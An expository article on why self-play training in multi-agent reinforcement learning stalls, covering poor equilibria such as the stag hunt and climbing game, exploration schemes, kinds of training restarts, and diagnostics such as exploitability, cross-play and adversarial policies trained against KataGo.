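# Exploration and Training Restarts in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning

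## Self-play training and what it means for it to stall

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and changes its behaviour to earn more reward in future. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents act in the same environment, and each agent's reward depends on what the others do. Researchers have trained players of Go, chess, poker and several video games this way, very often by letting an agent play against copies of itself.

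Self-play training often stalls. The agents settle early on one way of playing, and further training either changes little or cycles through the same strategies, although better ones exist. One response is to deliberately reset part of the process to an earlier point. In AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for the real-time strategy game StarCraft II, some agents were trained only to find weaknesses in the others and were periodically reset to their starting network weights. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues report in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that the final agents placed above 99.8% of officially ranked human players.

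### How one agent learns

At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward. The agent's policy, π(a|s), gives the probability of taking action a in state s. The policy is usually a neural network, and training changes the network's weights to maximize the expected total reward over an episode, such as one game. Many games give a reward only at the end, so a StarCraft II agent takes thousands of actions before it receives any signal about whether they were good.

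To cope with this delay, most methods also learn a value estimate, which predicts the total future reward from a given state if the agent follows its current policy. A second estimate predicts the total if the agent first takes a particular action in that state and then follows the policy. Subtracting the first estimate from the second gives the action's advantage, which is how much better the action is than the policy's average behavior in that state.

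Policy gradient methods use the advantage to adjust the policy directly. Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a doctoral thesis, gives the rule as

∇J(θ) = E[ ∇ log π(a|s) · A(s, a) ]

where θ stands for the network's weights, J for the expected total reward, A for the advantage, and E for an average over the states and actions in the agent's own games. In words: play some games, then make the actions that turned out better than average more likely and the others less likely. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview of the field, notes that policy gradient methods provably reach a local optimum for many common kinds of policy. A local optimum is a policy that no small change improves. A very different policy may still be far better.

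The rule learns only from actions the agent takes. An action whose probability has fallen close to zero almost never appears in the data, so if the agent underestimates it, the error goes uncorrected. Agents therefore need to explore, which means deliberately trying actions that currently look worse. A simple scheme called ε-greedy takes the best-looking action most of the time and a random one with probability ε. Boltzmann exploration chooses each action with a probability that depends on its estimated reward. Murphy compares them on two actions with estimates of 4.9 and 5.1. With ε at 0.1, ε-greedy tries the slightly worse action 5% of the time, while Boltzmann exploration tries it 45% of the time. When the estimates are 1 and 9, ε-greedy still tries the worse action 5% of the time, while Boltzmann exploration practically never does. Both schemes vary one action at a time, so they help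 little when the better strategy requires a specific long sequence of unusual actions.

### What changes when the other players also learn

Single-agent methods assume that the environment's responses do not depend on the agent's policy. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) points out that their convergence guarantees rest on this assumption. Other learners break it. In a two-player game, the chance that player 1 finds itself in state s′ after taking action a₁ is

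P₁(s′|s, a₁) = Σ P(s′|s, a₁, a₂) · π₂(a₂|s)

summed over the opponent's possible actions a₂. The rules of the game, P, stay fixed. The opponent's policy π₂ does not, and so the environment as player 1 experiences it shifts with every update the opponent makes. An action that deserved its high estimate ten thousand games ago may now be a blunder.

It follows that no policy is simply "the best". A best response is a policy that earns the most possible against a given opponent or mixture of opponents. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies in which each is a best response to the rest, so no player gains by changing its own policy alone. Two players may still gain by changing their policies together, and every player may earn little at an equilibrium.

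Self-play is training in which an agent's opponent or partner is its own current policy, sometimes mixed with earlier versions. In chess, one network can play both sides if the program swaps the roles of the two armies in the input. Self-play is convenient because the opponent always matches the learner's level, which *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes as a natural curriculum. *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026), a study of a card game with hidden hands, compared training against the current policy with training against saved earlier policies. Training against the current policy produced better agents, though with PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a widely used policy gradient method) the lead was only 1.4 to 3.2 percentage points across three measures. The study attributes this to saved opponents adding variety but putting less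 pressure on the learner to keep improving.

Self-play does not always reach an equilibrium. Suppose that in every round, each player trains a full best response to the other's previous policy. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) proves that if the policies ever stop changing, they form a Nash equilibrium, but it also gives an example in which they never stop. The policies do converge when each best response is "sub-game perfect", meaning optimal even in positions that the current opponent never allows. A trained network can hardly satisfy that condition, since it has little or no data from positions that do not arise.

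### Rock-paper-scissors, and games that are not contests

Rock-paper-scissors is the smallest game in which self-play fails. Let a win earn 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, and let the opponent play rock, paper and scissors with probabilities r, p and s. Then rock earns s − p on average, paper earns r − s, and scissors earns p − r. These averages add up to zero, so unless all three are zero, at least one is positive, and that move beats the opponent's policy on average. All three are zero only when r, p and s each equal one third.

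In rock-paper-scissors, every fixed action loses to another action, and any uneven mixture loses on average to some action. Against a player who chooses rock 40% of the time and paper and scissors 30% each, always playing paper wins an average of 0.1 points per game. The only Nash equilibrium is for both players to choose uniformly at random.

Plain self-play does not find it. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), a public account of the StarCraft II work, describes an agent that mostly plays rock giving way to one that plays paper, then scissors, then rock again. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, trace this to the structure of the game. In a transitive game, if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C, so an agent that beats its own latest version has improved. Rock-paper-scissors is non-transitive, and StarCraft II has similar cycles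 among its many armies and counter-armies.

Rock-paper-scissors is also a zero-sum game, in which one player wins whatever the other loses. Ding derives from the minimax theorem that a two-player zero-sum game has a single value, and that an equilibrium policy secures at least that value against any opponent. All equilibria are therefore equally good, and the only difficulty is reaching one.

That reassurance does not hold when players' interests overlap. In common-payoff games, all players receive the same reward. *Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026) lists the card game Hanabi and the cooking game Overcooked among the standard common-payoff tests. General-sum games place no restriction on the rewards, so they include mixtures of cooperation and competition, as in supply chains or joint ventures. Here different equilibria can give players very different rewards, and the only equilibrium may be a bad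 one. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two prisoners who both stay silent serve one year each, but either could go free by betraying the other, so the only equilibrium is for both to betray and serve three years each.

### Four conditions that look like a flat curve

Training has stalled when it no longer finds better or new strategies even though some exist. The usual sign is a flat training curve, but in self-play the choice of curve matters. In a symmetric zero-sum game, an agent breaks even against its current self at any skill level, so this result doesn't measure progress. A rating against saved or scripted opponents is more informative, but it can also go flat for at least four reasons.

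The agents may have settled in a poor equilibrium. Suppose two players each choose A or B. They earn 2 each if both choose A, 1 each if both choose B, and nothing if they differ. Both matching pairs are equilibria. If the partner plays A with probability q, then A earns 2q and B earns 1 − q, so a policy gradient update makes A more likely only when q exceeds one third. Two agents that both start below one third push each other towards B and stay there. The set of starting policies from which learning ends at a given equilibrium is that equilibrium's basin of attraction, so a random initialisation in effect picks a basin at random. In *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization*, Tang, Yu and colleagues (2021) found that standard policy gradient methods did the same in two grid worlds and the online game Agar.io. Even with advanced exploration techniques, the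 methods kept converging to an equilibrium that gave every player a lower reward than another equilibrium would have. This cannot happen in a two-player zero-sum game, where all equilibria have the same value, but an agent there can still stop at a local optimum that is not an equilibrium.

In cycling, the policy keeps changing, but the changes cancel out. Each new version beats the last but loses to some older one, a loss of skill that researchers call forgetting. An overall rating can hide this loss. In a simplified version of the AlphaStar set-up, Vinyals and colleagues found that plain self-play reached 1,519 Elo points (a scale computed from wins and losses), close to the 1,540 of the best mixture of opponents they tried. But the self-play agents did worse against their own past versions.

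An agent can also beat every opponent it has met and keep a weakness that none of them exploits. Vinyals and colleagues describe a StarCraft II policy that has learned to fight with ground units. A first clumsy attempt to use air units lowers its win rate, and randomly varying single actions will almost never produce the thousands of well-ordered steps that a competent air attack requires. Air attacks therefore never appear in training, and no agent learns to defend against them. DeepMind adds that the process reinforces itself, because a strategy that needs more practice looks steadily worse as the agent abandons it. Good results against a fixed set of opponents do not rule out such a weakness. Ding observes that, outside poker, much of the celebrated work in multi-agent learning measured success against fixed agents or in a few games against people, so it is unclear how the policies would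 fare against an adversary who studied them. AlphaStar likewise earned its ranking in anonymous matches, which its developers acknowledge do not directly measure how exploitable it is under repeated play.

Self-play may instead stall because the network has lost plasticity, the ability to keep learning from new data. Long training can reduce plasticity. For instance, some units may come to output zero for every input, after which the gradient no longer changes their weights. This is a particular concern in self-play because the opponents keep changing, and the data changes with them. Training a new network on the same games distinguishes plasticity loss from other causes of a stall. If the new network learns from games that no longer improve the old one, the opponents were still providing useful training data.

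Some plateaus do not belong on this list. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) reports a run whose progress faded about 400 Elo points below the top of its reference scale, which was calibrated using the chess program Stockfish 13. The paper proposes testing a larger network, more search during self-play, reusing old games less and storing them for longer. These changes address ordinary limits of capacity and data, which have not yet been tested as explanations and which restarting the same recipe would not obviously remove. Training has also not stalled if the curve is flat because the policy is already close to optimal.

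### Four operations that people call restarts

The word "restart" covers operations that differ in what they throw away.

| Operation | What goes back | What stays | Condition it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random restart | All weights, to a new random initialisation | Only the code and settings | Poor equilibrium: the new run may start in another basin of attraction |
| Reset of one agent in a population | That agent's weights, to a starting point | The other agents and all saved copies | Unexposed weakness: the agent may find a different line of attack |
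| Partial reset | Some layers of a network | The remaining layers | Lost plasticity: the new layers can learn again |
| Start from a saved game state | The game, to a position stored earlier | All weights | Unexposed weakness: the agent practises positions it would seldom reach from the opening |

What an agent is reset to matters as much as the reset itself. AlphaStar reset agents to a supervised agent, a network trained to imitate human games, rather than to random weights. The supervised agent already played better than 84% of ranked human players. An agent could be reset just after it added a copy of itself to the pool of opponents, so others could still train against the strategy it had found. A random restart preserves earlier strategies only if someone saves the old policies and brings them into the new run.

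None of these operations stops cycling by itself. A fresh self-play run in rock-paper-scissors starts at a different point in the same cycle, because the cycle comes from combining this game with training only against the latest version. The remedy is to change the opponents. Fictitious self-play, for example, trains against a uniform mixture of all previous policies, and in two-player zero-sum games that mixture converges to a Nash equilibrium. A random restart doesn't help in the prisoner's dilemma either, because the game has no better equilibrium for a new run to find.

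## Why learners settle early and stop exploring

Learning agents often give up on a better strategy because it earns less as long as the other agents keep playing as they do now. This can happen without any agent misjudging anything. It occurs even in games with two players and two actions, where neither long games nor neural networks can be the cause.

### The stag hunt

The standard example is the stag hunt, which goes back to Rousseau. Two hunters are tracking a stag when a hare appears, and each must decide whether to stay with the stag or kill the hare. Tang and colleagues give each hunter 4 if both stay with the stag and 1 if both take the hare. If only one takes the hare, that hunter earns 3 and the other loses 10.

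Let q be the probability that the partner plays Stag. On average, the two actions earn

Stag: 4q − 10(1 − q) = 14q − 10

Hare: 3q + 1(1 − q) = 2q + 1

Stag is better only if 12q > 11, so the partner must play Stag more than 11/12 of the time, or about 92%. Both hunters playing Stag is an equilibrium, and so is both playing Hare. But a hunter who switches alone loses 1 point if both were playing Stag and 11 points if both were playing Hare.

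Tang and colleagues prove a limit on how often policy gradient learning finds the better equilibrium. In their proof, each policy is a single number, the probability of playing Stag, and each starts at a random value between 0 and 1. Call the payoffs a = 4, b = 3, c = −10 and d = 1, and let ε = (a − b)/(d − c), which is 1/11 here. Whenever ε lies between 0 and 1, the probability of ending at the Stag equilibrium is at most

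(2ε + ε²)/(1 + 2ε + ε²) = 1 − 1/(1 + ε)²

With these payoffs, the limit is 1 − (11/12)², or about 16%. If the penalty for hunting the stag alone is 100 instead of 10, the limit falls to about 2%.

The true chance is much lower, because the bound counts every start in which at least one hunter is above 11/12. Suppose one hunter starts with a 95% chance of choosing Stag and the other with a 20% chance. The second hunter's gradient points towards Stag, but the first hunter's points towards Hare, and the first hunter's probability falls below 11/12 long before the second's can rise above it. If both take small steps at the same time, they reach the Stag equilibrium only when their starting probabilities add up to more than 11/6. This happens in 1 start in 72, or 1.4%. When the lone stag hunter loses 100, it happens in about 1 start in 5,200.

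Even these figures assume that starting policies are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A newly initialised network usually gives its actions roughly equal probabilities, so here it starts near 50%, far below the threshold. Tang and colleagues also trained agents with PPO on four versions of the game, in which a lone stag hunter lost 5, 20, 50 or 100. In ten runs of each version, the agents rarely reached the Stag equilibrium, and did so less often as the loss grew.

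### Why a little exploration does not help

Random exploration can fail to move agents off a poor action when the better one pays only if they choose it together, even though the usual advice is to try the alternatives more often. Suppose both hunters play Hare but each tries Stag at random 1% of the time. In 10,000 rounds, they try Stag together once on average, while one of them tries it alone and loses 10 in about 200 rounds. Stag therefore looks worth 0.01 × 4 − 0.99 × 10 = −9.86, against 1.02 for Hare.

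Those estimates are correct. Exploration helps when an agent has undervalued an action, but here more data only makes the agent more certain that Stag is a bad choice. Even if both hunters choose completely at random, Stag earns −3 on average and Hare earns 2. The hunters would have to switch to Stag at about the same time and keep choosing it, which almost never happens when each deviates randomly and independently. Tang and colleagues instead train on randomly altered payoffs, a method related to random restarts.

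### The same trap when agents share one reward

In the stag hunt, a hunter risks being let down by a partner with its own interests. Agents can get stuck in the same way even when they all receive the same reward, a problem researchers call relative overgeneralisation. *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) defines it as occurring when the actions of a worse equilibrium earn more on average with an arbitrary partner than the actions of a better one.

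Agents can start to settle too early before they have learned anything. *Mitigating Relative Over-Generalization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example with three actions, where agents receive a reward of 3 if both choose A but a penalty of 6 if only one does. A is the better choice only if the partner chooses it with probability above 2/5. Untrained agents that choose uniformly at random each choose A with probability 1/3, so both learn to avoid it.

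The standard test is the climbing game, which Claus and Boutilier introduced in 1998 and *QSIM* (2026) still uses to test whether a new algorithm can escape local optima. Both agents receive the reward shown:

| Row player's action | Column player: A | Column player: B | Column player: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 6 | 5 |
| B | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| C | 11 | −30 | 0 |

The best reward is 11, when the row player chooses C and the column player chooses A. But against a random partner, the row player's actions A, B and C earn averages of 3.7, −7.7 and −6.3, so it moves towards A. The column player's actions earn averages of −6.3, −5.7 and 1.7, so it moves towards C, and the pair now earns 5. The column player can then raise the reward to 6 by switching to B, and the row player can raise it to 7 by also switching to B. Neither agent can then raise the reward by switching alone, and switching alone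 to its action in the best pair would drop the reward to −30.

Random exploration can stop the agents even earlier. If the row player tries each of its other two actions more than 4% of the time, its occasional plays of C make B too risky for the column player. The column player then stays on C, and the pair remains at 5. If they explored less, they would reach 7, but still not 11.

Experiments match this arithmetic closely. In *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (2020), each episode of the game lasts 25 steps, so a pair that earns 7 at every step gets 175 and a perfect pair gets 275. In *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* (2023), three comparison methods scored 150 to 175, while another method scored 275 with an "optimistic" update, which gives less weight to disappointing results because a partner's mistake may have caused them.

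The same two papers use a second test, the penalty game. It has two good pairs of actions worth 10 each, a safe pair worth 2, and a penalty k when each agent picks its action from a different good pair. Against a partner that acts at random, a good action averages (10 + k)/3 and the safe one 2/3, so the safe action looks better once k is below −8. With k at 0, all four methods reached the maximum of 250 per episode. With k at −25, −50, −75 and −100, the optimistic method still scored 250, while the other three always scored 50, which is what the safe pair earns. Optimism suits these games because low rewards come from poor coordination. It would be riskier in the stag hunt, where a partner that plays Hare may keep doing so.

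Sharing information during training helps less than one might expect. Many methods train agents with a centralised critic, which estimates value using every agent's actions. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that in the climbing game, such a critic gives each agent the same policy gradient, on average, as a separate critic would. The centralised critic can learn that one pair of actions is worth 11, but each agent's update averages over its partner's current behaviour, and the partner rarely plays its half of that pair.

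### Why equilibria hold on to learners

An equilibrium is strict if every player would lose by changing only its own action. Both equilibria of the stag hunt are strict, and so are the climbing game's outcomes worth 7 and 11. *Survival of the strictest* (Giannou, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Mertikopoulos, 2021) proves that, for a broad family of methods called "follow the regularized leader", strict equilibria are exactly the ones where learners stay. An agent using such a method keeps a running total of each action's estimated payoffs and favours the actions with the highest totals. A regulariser, a penalty on extreme policies, keeps the agent from committing too early.

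According to the theorem, agents that start close enough to a strict equilibrium will stay near it and converge to it with high probability. The closer they start, the higher this probability can be. Only strict equilibria have this property. The only equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors lacks it because every action earns the same there, so a player who moves away from the even mixture has no incentive to return.

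In *No-regret learning and mixed Nash equilibria*, Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues (2020) had already shown that non-strict equilibria cannot attract these learners in this way, but their model assumed continuous learning without noise. Giannou and colleagues extend the result to agents that learn in discrete steps and see only their own payoffs. These agents also explore at random, at a rate that falls to zero, but they still settle at strict equilibria.

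Exponential weights, one method in this family, makes an action's probability proportional to e raised to the power of its total payoff times a step size. If the partner in the stag hunt plays Stag 1% of the time, Hare's total grows by 10.88 more per round than Stag's. With a step size of 0.01, the odds of playing Stag rather than Hare shrink by a factor of more than 50,000 within 100 rounds. The partner is also shifting toward Hare in the same way, which widens the gap further.

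The theorem explains why training for longer is a poor remedy for a bad equilibrium. However, it does not give the size of an equilibrium's basin of attraction, and it covers games with a finite list of actions rather than neural networks playing long games.

#### Raising and lowering exploration

A temporary increase in exploration can move agents out of the behavior they have settled into, but the new behavior may be worse. *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Leonardos and Piliouras, 2020) studies agents that use a smooth version of Q-learning, a method that learns a value for each action, with Boltzmann exploration. Once learning settles, the probability of each action is proportional to exp(r/δ), where r is the action's average reward and δ is the exploration rate. When δ is zero, the agents play a Nash equilibrium, and when it is very high, they choose at random.

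Leonardos and Piliouras use a milder stag hunt than Tang and colleagues. The hunters get 3 each if both hunt the stag and 1.5 each if both hunt hares. If they choose differently, the stag hunter gets 0 and the hare hunter gets 2. Stag is therefore the better choice if the partner plays it more than 60% of the time. Suppose both agents have learned to play Stag and slowly raise the exploration parameter δ together. Until δ reaches about 0.36, they still play Stag at least 82% of the time. Just above that value, the resting point near Stag disappears, and the probability of Stag falls to about 2%. Lowering δ to zero again doesn't return the agents to Stag, because each now faces a partner that plays Hare. Leonardos and Piliouras show that enough exploration by just one of the agents has the same effect.

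In other games, raising exploration and then lowering it again helps. Leonardos and Piliouras also tested a game with ten actions per player and random payoffs, in which both players benefit from increasing the same function of their joint actions. The agents started near each of the 100 possible pairs of actions and first settled at various local optima. After exploration had risen and fallen once, every run ended at the same optimum, which in this case was the best one. Leonardos and Piliouras prove that the gain or loss from exploring can be arbitrarily large, depending on the game.

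In two-action games where the players agree on which equilibrium is better, the agents end up at the risk-dominant equilibrium. In a symmetric game, this is the equilibrium whose action earns more against a partner who picks at random. In the stag hunt, it is Hare, the worse equilibrium, but in some other games the safer equilibrium is also the better one. Raising exploration partway through training is therefore a gamble unless one knows which kind of game it is.

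#### Mistakes that never stop

In economics, *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Mailath, Kandori and Rob, 1993) reaches a similar conclusion using a model of a population whose members tend to adopt whichever strategy is doing better, but occasionally switch at random. In symmetric games with two actions and two strict equilibria, a large population spends almost all its time at the risk-dominant equilibrium in the long run if random switches are rare. *Coalitional stochastic stability* (2008) credits Young with a matching result from 1993.

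The reason is that it takes far fewer simultaneous mistakes to move a group from Stag to Hare than from Hare to Stag. Suppose 120 hunters have Tang and colleagues' payoffs. If all of them play Stag, about 10 simultaneous mistakes bring the share of Stag players below 11/12, and the rest then do better by switching to Hare. If all of them play Hare, it takes about 110 simultaneous mistakes to make Stag the better choice for the rest. When mistakes are rare, 110 at once are far less likely than 10.

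This result predicts where a population will eventually end up, so it may be of little use for a training run of limited length. *Coalitional stochastic stability* notes Ellison's finding that random errors can take an extremely long time to move a population. In most runs, the starting policies and early learning probably matter more. The paper also describes Bergin and Lipman's objection that if the rate of mistakes can differ between situations, a suitable choice of rates can make any stable state the long-run outcome. For instance, agents that experiment less when they are earning a lot could stay at the Stag equilibrium.

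### Strategies that take thousands of steps

A single agent can fall into much the same trap without a partner. Vinyals and colleagues describe a StarCraft II agent that gives up on air units after a clumsy first attempt. The advantage of building an aircraft depends on how the current policy would use it. Because the agent has only ever commanded ground units, it wastes the aircraft and often loses. The update then makes it less likely to build aircraft, so it gets fewer games in which to practise flying them. The advantage estimate is again correct, because building aircraft is a bad choice for an agent that cannot fly them.

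An agent will not find a workable air attack by chance. If the attack needed only 20 particular actions in a row, and the agent chose each with a probability of 10%, it would complete the sequence about once in 10²⁰ attempts. Vinyals and colleagues compared versions of their method in experiments that ran for only 10¹⁰ steps. The real task is also much harder than this example, since a game involves thousands of actions and AlphaStar has about 10²⁶ possible choices at each step.

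AlphaStar addresses this problem by borrowing strategies from people. Every AlphaStar agent starts from the supervised agent, which imitates human games. During reinforcement learning, a KL penalty grows as the learning agent's action probabilities move away from the supervised agent's. In some games, the learning agent also receives a reward for following a strategy taken from a human game, such as the order in which the player put up buildings.

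In a simplified set-up, Vinyals and colleagues measured what each of these contributed:

| Training | Elo |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without human data | 149 |
| Imitation of human games only | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning that starts from the imitation network | 1,020 |
| The same, plus the KL penalty | 1,400 |
| The same, plus the human strategies | 1,540 |

Starting from human play improved on pure imitation by only 84 points, and adding the KL penalty gained another 380. A likely explanation is that the starting network already contains many strategies, but reinforcement learning discards the ones that don't bring immediate reward unless something preserves them.

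An agent's opponents also limit what it can learn, because it sees only the states that their play allows. If no opponent builds aircraft, the agent can't practise against aircraft until the opponents change, however much it varies its own actions.

### Rivals as a source of exploration

Some researchers see the changing opponents in multi-agent training as its great advantage. Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*, argue that other learners can push an agent out of a local optimum where it would otherwise stay. Their example is a person alone at a Go board who tries to surround as much territory as possible with black stones. The best solution is to place stones all along the edge, and once the person finds it, there is nothing left to learn. Adding a second player with white stones turns the task into Go, which has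 occupied people for thousands of years.

According to Leibo and colleagues, each time one player finds a good response, the other player's current strategy loses value. The other player must then learn something new, which changes the problem for the first. They call the resulting series of challenges an autocurriculum, because the learners generate it themselves, and they call its effect on each learner "exploration by exploitation". An agent that always does what currently seems best still meets new situations, because its surroundings keep changing. For example, an experienced ground fighter would learn to shoot down aircraft because it had begun to lose to them.

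Leibo and colleagues' main evidence comes from self-play in board games. AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned Go without human games, rediscovered several standard corner sequences that human experts use, and later dropped some of them for new variations. During training, its successor AlphaZero changed which chess openings it played most often. Both programs also search through possible continuations before they move, so the changing opponent is not the only source of their new strategies. Leibo and colleagues also cite Malthusian reinforcement learning, in which successful groups of agents grow larger, which increases competition. Their paper, a self-described manifesto, is mostly an argument and reports no new experiments.

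Leibo and colleagues warn that the challenges in an autocurriculum may repeat, either because the game is cyclic, like rock-paper-scissors, or because the agents forget how to beat older strategies. Successful self-play methods generally train against a large and varied set of older policies to prevent this. In games with few strategies, they expect play to approach a Nash equilibrium, where new challenges stop appearing. They answer "Perhaps not" to the question of whether autocurricula will produce enough variety to keep agents learning. They suggest that people escape the cycles because an exceptionally long cultural memory lets one innovation build on another.

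Cooperation is even harder to learn. Leibo and colleagues note that complex behaviour rarely arises by chance, and is exponentially less likely to when several agents must discover it together. Two hunters who both play Hare put no pressure on each other to change, so no autocurriculum begins. A contest such as StarCraft II does create pressure, but only after a rival has learned to attack well in a new way. Before a rival can teach the ground fighter about aircraft, it must get through the same thousands of steps itself, and it will lose games while it learns.

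## How to tell whether a training run has stalled

An agent's game results can fail to show that its training run has stalled. Its results against its current self are always even, and its Elo rating against other opponents can rise for a long time while its policy stays easy to beat.

Elo gives each player a single number. In the version that Vinyals and colleagues used, a player rated r₁ beats a player rated r₂ with probability

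1 / (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂)/400))

If A is rated above B and B above C, the formula always favours A over C. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues class this model among those suited to transitive games in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019). In rock-paper-scissors, all three moves get the same rating, so the formula predicts an even match between rock and paper, although paper always wins.

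Suppose an agent plays ten opponents with equal ratings. It beats nine of them 60% of the time and loses every game to the tenth. Its average win rate is 54%, which puts its rating 64 points above the pool. After more training, it beats the nine 90% of the time but still always loses to the tenth. Its average win rate is now 81% and its rating is 580 points above the pool, but anyone who copies the tenth opponent will beat it every time.

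### Exploitability

Exploitability is how much a worst-case opponent can win against a policy. Let J(π₁, π₂) be player 1's average reward in a two-player zero-sum game, so that player 2 receives −J. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, define it as

expl(π) = [ max J(π₁′, π₂) − min J(π₁, π₂′) ] / 2

The maximum is over all policies π₁′ for player 1, and the minimum is over all policies π₂′ for player 2. The result is an opponent's average payoff when it plays a best response and takes each seat half the time.

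Take a policy that plays rock 50% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 20%, in both seats. Against it, rock earns 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, paper earns 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, and scissors earns 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2. The best response is always paper. It earns 0.3 as player 1, and as player 2 it holds the policy to −0.3, so

expl = [0.3 − (−0.3)] / 2 = 0.3

In rock-paper-scissors, always playing rock has an exploitability of 1, the highest possible, while an even mixture of the three moves has an exploitability of 0. Both policies break even against themselves.

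The average over seats matters when the rules favour one side. In 3×3 Dark Hex, a board game where players cannot see each other's pieces, Rudolph and colleagues calculate that player 1 wins every game if both sides play perfectly. For a perfect pair of policies, the maximum and the minimum are both 1, so the exploitability is zero even though player 2 always loses.

### Saved copies and held-out opponents

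Computing this number takes too much compute for most training runs, so they use substitutes. The one that needs the least compute is to play the current agent against its saved copies and look at the lowest win rate. This test immediately reveals an agent that is cycling through rock, paper and scissors, because the current version loses every game to one of the saved copies.

In the simplified AlphaStar set-up, Elo ratings and the lowest win rate against past versions ranked two training methods in opposite order. Plain self-play scored 376 Elo points more than training against a uniform mixture of past policies. But its lowest win rate against past versions, averaged over training, was 46%, compared with 69% for the uniform mixture.

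The lowest of many noisy win rates is biased downwards. If an agent plays 100 games against each of 50 equally strong copies of itself, its lowest win rate will typically be about 39%. Replaying the worst match-ups can help show whether the agent has forgotten something or the low win rates were noise. Testing against earlier versions also misses any weakness that none of them exploited, such as having no defence against aircraft.

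Results against held-out opponents are better evidence of progress than a rating within the league, but they cover only strategies that the developers thought of. Vinyals and colleagues trained agents to follow 17 hand-picked strategies, such as early flying units, and kept these agents out of AlphaStar's training. They counted a strategy as beaten if the main agent won more than 80 of 160 games against it, and the share of beaten strategies rose steadily over the 44 days of training. This threshold is lenient, since a strategy that wins 45% of its games still counts as beaten.

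A fixed set of opponents can miss weaknesses that agents trained to exploit a program would find. In *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors*, Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues (2023) tested 43 hand-written programs that try to predict each other's moves over 1,000 rounds per game. For each program, they recorded the most that any existing program won against it, then trained eight agents specifically to beat it. On average, the existing programs found 75.2% of the losses that the trained agents found. The true share may be lower, because the trained agents were not perfect either. Average results were a poor guide to the worst case. One program won 232 points per game on average but lost 112 to its worst opponent.

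### Cross-play between separate runs

Cross-play pairs agents from different training runs to test whether an agent has learned to play the game or only to play with one particular partner. It requires several full runs.

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, trained pairs of agents several times with the same algorithm and settings, changing only the random seed. They then paired every player 1 with every player 2 and recorded the two agents' combined reward, averaged over 100 games. In the resulting table, the diagonal holds pairs that trained together and the other cells hold strangers. If D is the mean of the diagonal and O the mean of the other cells, the proportional loss is

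R = (D − O) / D

Joint-policy correlation is the loss in reward when agents play with partners they did not train with. It was large in laser tag, where two agents with a limited field of view score points by hitting each other with a light beam. On one small map, pairs that had trained together earned 30.44 and pairs that had not earned 20.03, a loss of 34.2%. On two larger maps, where the agents saw a smaller part of their surroundings, the losses were just over 60% and 71.7%.

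Every agent had trained equally long under the same conditions, so poor training cannot explain the drop. The agents' policies had overfitted to the habits of the one partner they trained with. Two other tests support this reading. When the agents only collected apples or walked to a destination, they did almost as well with unfamiliar partners as with familiar ones, with losses of 0.3% and 2.2%. Lanctot and colleagues suggest that these tasks need no coordination. When they trained laser-tag agents against a mixture of policies instead of one partner, the losses fell to between 5.5% and 15%.

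Cross-play can also reveal that runs have reached different equilibria. In the earlier game, where matching on A gives each player 2 and matching on B gives each player 1, suppose two of five runs settle on A and three on B. Pairs from the same run average a combined score of 2.8, while pairs from different runs average 1, a loss of 64%. The same-run scores on the diagonal are enough to show that some runs found a better outcome than others. But if all five runs had settled on B, there would be no loss, and neither the diagonal nor the cross-play scores would show that a better outcome exists.

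In a zero-sum game the combined reward is always zero, so the comparison has to use each player's own reward instead.

### Training a new attacker

A more demanding test is to freeze the agent and train a new one to beat it. The new agent's average winnings are a lower bound on exploitability, since a best response would win at least as much. This test can expose a weakness nobody had thought of, and it has done so in an agent that plays far better than any human.

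KataGo is an open-source Go program that learned by self-play. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained attackers against frozen copies of it. The attackers could query KataGo's network but not see its weights. They started from random weights and faced successively stronger versions, because an untrained attacker would lose every game to the strongest version and learn very little.

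The first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, and its training used 0.13% as much compute as KataGo's. A simple rule about when to pass stopped the attacker completely, so Wang and colleagues trained another one against the patched program.

The second attacker lures KataGo into forming a ring-shaped group of stones and then captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture, often just one move before. The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which it is much stronger than the best human players. KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games when it examined 10 million positions per move, which can take over an hour. Training this attacker took about 14% as much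 compute as training KataGo.

The attacker plays Go badly. Amateurs beat it, it beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals, a cycle that no set of Elo ratings can represent. The attacker's losses to amateurs matter for the diagnosis because an attacker that beat everyone else too would simply be a stronger player. A Go expert on the team learned the attacker's strategy from game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help.

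#### Attempts to repair KataGo

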